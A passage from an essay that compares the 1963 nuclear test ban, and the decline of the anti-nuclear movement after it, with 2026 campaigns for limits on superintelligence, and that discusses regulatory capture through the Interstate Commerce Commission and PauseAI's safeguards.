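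Several officials later gave the public much of the credit for the treaty. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, named SANE, the group Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling as the main influences pushing the president towards it. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, agreed that "world opinion" had been the primary cause. Their accounts are strong evidence because both men worked for Kennedy and had little reason to flatter protesters.

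But *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) gives the governments a different motive. Both superpowers worried that West Germany might build nuclear weapons, which a ban on atmospheric tests would make much harder. Khrushchev had also concluded from the Cuban missile crisis that confrontation had failed. This helps explain why Moscow agreed, and why in 1963 rather than 1960. The protests better explain why the two governments chose testing as the subject of an agreement, and why they banned the tests that produced most of the fallout.

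### Testing underground

The treaty left out underground tests because banning them would have required the two sides to settle their dispute over inspections. Each side could already detect atmospheric explosions from a distance. Leaving out underground tests also made the treaty easier to get through the Senate. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the ban might increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground.

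The yearly counts by Fedchenko, in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, make it possible to compare what the three signatories did before and after.

| Tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | In the atmosphere or under water | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 to 1963 | 457 | 136 | 593 |
| 1964 to 1992 | 0 | 1,199 | 1,199 |

About two thirds of their tests therefore came after 1963, the year of the treaty. Boyer points out that the United States tested more in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. By Fedchenko's counts, it conducted 229 tests from 1964 to 1968 and 153 from 1959 to 1963, but the earlier period includes most of the moratorium. The totals for the three countries together were almost the same, at 307 in the later period and 293 in the earlier one. The treaty moved testing underground but did not make it less frequent, and it allowed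 far more tests than the informal moratorium had.

All three signatories kept to the ban, so people everywhere breathed in and ate less fallout than they would have if the superpowers had gone on testing in the atmosphere. This was what many of the ban's supporters most wanted. But France and China, which stayed outside the ban, carried out another 69 atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that some underground explosions also leaked radioactive material.

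The danger of nuclear war remained. Both superpowers continued to develop new warheads through underground tests, and the United States built missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets. Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1975 that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

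### The movement after the treaty

The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded after only 25 turned up in the spring of 1964. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. Three years later SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

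Boyer thinks the treaty contributed to this decline in two ways. It looked like progress, which reassured people who already preferred not to think about the bomb. It also put the explosions out of sight, so television crews had nothing to film, and novels and films about nuclear war dwindled. He also lists other causes. The government promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap electricity and medical wonders, and strategists argued that large arsenals would prevent a war. Then the Vietnam War came to dominate the news and absorb the campaigners' energy. In a 1969 poll that let people name two or three important problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% the danger of nuclear war.

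The start of the decline is hard to attribute to Vietnam, because the Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the major American escalation of February 1965. However, students at the University of Wisconsin had already dropped the nuclear issue for Vietnam in the autumn of 1963. The effect of relief after the Cuban crisis is harder to separate from that of the treaty, because both came at about the same time and had the same result. SANE had also lost its student branch after 1960, when it excluded communists in response to a senator's accusations.

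Outside the United States, the movement did not shrink at once. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored*, a 1998 book chapter, reports that about 200,000 people in thirteen countries joined the antinuclear Easter marches of 1962, and that half a million in twenty countries marched in 1964. Within a few years that campaign had almost vanished too. The treaty was therefore probably one of several causes of the decline, and a more important one in America than elsewhere.

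Wittner dates the nuclear disarmament movement's revival to the late 1970s, so it was weak for more than ten years and could do little about the new missiles during that time. In 1967 Wiesner, who had credited campaigners with the test ban, remarked that the public seemed to care little about missile defence. A movement against superintelligence may not have ten years to recover.

### The case for the treaty as a first step

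Cameron counts the test ban, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 1972 agreements on missiles as the foundation of today's arms control. In his account, the 1963 talks produced understandings that went well beyond testing. The Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone, and American troops would stay in West Germany, which would remain without nuclear weapons. The two superpowers also learned that they shared some fears, which allowed them to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons a few years later.

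Boyer's evidence doesn't refute this, because he judges the treaties by their effect on the arms race and Cameron judges them by their effect on the risk of war. More warheads do not necessarily make a war more likely. If the test ban helped keep West Germany from building a bomb, it may have prevented a crisis worse than several hundred underground explosions.

In the treaty's preamble, the three governments said they would seek a permanent end to all nuclear tests, but they set no date. Countries did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996, and it is still not in force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not. The superpowers negotiated the later treaties under little pressure from a mass movement and chose limits that suited them. The 1972 agreements, for example, capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile.

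The test ban may therefore have helped negotiations while weakening the movement. For AI, the same trade-off would be worthwhile if governments that had started to cooperate went on to limit the training of more powerful models without public pressure, but not if they needed that pressure. The second case seems more likely, since a ban on training would hurt their own companies far more than the test ban hurt the weapons laboratories.

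### Political will in other hands

Even a movement that keeps its supporters may not control what politicians do with them. In 2026 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, relayed this worry from a private group chat in response to da Rui and Fournes. Campaigners are trying to build political will for a treaty, but they are not especially skilled politicians. The worry is that people with more political skill will notice a large group of angry voters whom nobody firmly controls and use them for something else.

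AI companies could do this by setting up a consortium to regulate themselves and getting it a seat on the panel that decides which research is allowed. They could then use that seat to forbid everyone else's research while continuing their own under an exemption for "AI alignment research", meaning work on making AI do what people intend. Even an international treaty could contain such an exemption. Campaigners would have won the law they asked for, but the companies most likely to build superintelligence would have fewer competitors.

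A government could do something similar. If voters believed that private companies should not control superintelligence, officials could move the work into a secret national project and call it a safety measure. Rival governments would then have good reason to speed up.

The commenter who relayed the argument did not fully accept it and still favoured campaigning for a global halt. The commenter cited the Interstate Commerce Commission as an example of capture. Congress created it in 1887 to protect the public from the railways, but the railways may have later used it to suppress competition.

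### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Historians disagree about this example. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railway executives had wanted federal regulation from early on, because price wars were ruining them and their private agreements to hold up prices kept collapsing. If he was right, the industry had helped to shape the commission from the start rather than capturing it later. Lee Benson had earlier credited the law mainly to New York merchants who wanted lower freight charges.

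The commission's early record doesn't fit a simple story of capture either. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission had no power to set rates, and Congress gave it that power only in 1906. The commission then used the power against the railways. In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), Albro Martin blamed it for depriving the railways of investment by refusing rate increases in the years before the First World War.

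The commenter's description fits the later decades better. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the commission at first relied on farmers and shippers for political support, but came to depend on the railways as that support weakened. It then favoured the railways over barges and trucks. Congress had put interstate trucking under the commission's control in 1935, and new trucking firms then needed its permission to enter the business. This also benefited established truckers. Congress loosened the rules for both industries in 1980 and abolished the commission in 1995.

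If Huntington was right, lost momentum can lead to capture. An agency needs political allies, and when the public stops paying attention, the regulated companies may be the only ones left. Campaigners who get an AI regulator created would have to keep watching it for decades, which is hard when their supporters think they have already won.

### PauseAI's safeguards and the case for captured rules

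Da Rui and Fournes list capture among the ways their movement could fail. Replying to the comment, PauseAI agreed that the threat was real but said good design could prevent capture. It said its demand should be "tamper-evident", so that supporters would notice if a politician quietly changed it, and that policy experts should look for loopholes in each proposal before the movement endorses it. PauseAI also expects committed volunteers, who are in contact with one another and the central organisation, to be harder to mislead than people who only sign petitions.

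These measures protect the movement better than they protect a law. PauseAI can stop a chapter that drifts from using its name, which is why it describes capture as "reversible by design". It has no such power over a federal agency or an international panel. The check for loopholes is its most useful safeguard for a law, because an exemption for alignment research would be visible in a draft treaty. But a regulator can also grant exemptions after the law has passed.

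Another commenter argued that a captured regulator might still be better than none, because with fewer competitors the remaining companies could slow down if they wanted to. Suppose eight companies are building superintelligence, and each has a 5% chance of losing control of it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses control is 34%. If a captured regulator shut down six of them, the chance would fall to about 10%. Each of the remaining two would have to become almost four times as likely to lose control to cancel this benefit.

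That could happen if the two companies took over the others' chips and researchers and no longer feared the regulator. The risks are also unlikely to be independent, since the companies use similar methods, so closing six companies would help less than calculated. The first commenter replied that a captured regime might entrench the companies or leave China alone in the lead. The second thought these outcomes would make good regulation harder to achieve later but were not clearly worse than open competition.

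The second commenter has the better argument about the immediate risk, at least if the companies use their protection to slow down. But capture would make a treaty less likely. Companies protected from domestic competition would have more money and better access to officials, and they would lobby against any agreement that ended their exemption. Chinese officials would see the American government protecting its two strongest developers and could easily take them for a national project.

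Private diplomacy was suggested in the same thread as an alternative to a public movement, on the grounds that a small group is harder to take over. Outsiders may find it harder to redirect a small group of insiders, but the companies are insiders too. The second commenter also pointed out that companies can take over an institution however its founders won it, as happened with the Interstate Commerce Commission, so the warning applies to private diplomacy as much as to public movements.

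### First stage or substitute in 2026

The steps Trump and Xi took in 2026 could be the start of negotiated limits, or they could let both leaders appear to address the danger while the race continues. Officials may describe an agreement the same way in either case, so its contents are a better guide than their statements.

| Sign of a first stage | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A limit on developing more powerful AI | None |
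| Verification, or joint work on how to do it | None announced |
| A date for agreeing on the next restriction | None; the September plan set only a date for more talks |
| Written terms that both governments accept | Separate statements on the dialogue and incident channel, nothing in writing on military AI |
| A cost that a government or company has accepted | None |

Verification looks especially distant. In September Trump told reporters that a country in the lead does not "open it up", according to CBS News, and inspections would require doing so. The two governments announced the incident channel without a starting date, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported. None of the written statements released after the Shenzhen talks mention the understanding about military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control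 of military SI*, so either side could later deny having promised anything specific.

The best evidence for a first stage is a remark Trump made after the Shenzhen summit. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). But he ruled out rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Investors value AI companies largely for the models they expect the companies to build, so this condition probably excludes a ban on building those models. At the summit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

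Communication channels have come before real limits in the past. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the test ban. But by then they had been negotiating over tests for five years and knew what they disagreed about. The United States and China have not begun to negotiate over limits on AI development.

At present the 2026 steps look more like a substitute, but one so weak that few campaigners are likely to mistake it for a victory. PauseAI UK held its largest march the day after Bessent announced the understanding on military AI. In late November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027.

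A stronger agreement could do the movement more harm. Suppose the two governments signed a treaty that banned fully autonomous weapons and required companies to report serious incidents, with inspectors to check both. It would meet most of the tests in the table, as the 1963 treaty would have, and it might prevent a war. But it would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model. Campaigners could welcome the treaty and still ask for a deadline for the governments to agree on limits to training. Without a deadline, supporters might reasonably assume those limits would follow.

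### The movement's part in the 2026 steps

The case that campaigners influenced these steps rests largely on timing. Campaigners had been asking the heads of the biggest AI companies for months to endorse a slower pace, and the company heads did so in September, shortly before the Washington summit. Protesters marching in San Francisco called for a treaty just before the Shenzhen meeting, after which Trump promised guardrails. But the march was small, and the governments had planned since September to discuss AI in November.

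Other causes could have produced the same steps. Both governments had reason to want an incident channel after AI agents broke into company systems in July. Even without protests, both can see the danger of a machine starting a war by mistake. The Republicans' losses in the November elections might have made Trump more responsive to voters, but Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told Global Times that the losses had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

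Historians can trace the influence of the fallout protests because Kennedy's advisers described it and Kennedy used SANE's co-chair as a go-between. Similar evidence for 2026 would be an official's notes or memoirs that name the campaigners, or a record of a senator telling the White House that voters were asking for an agreement.
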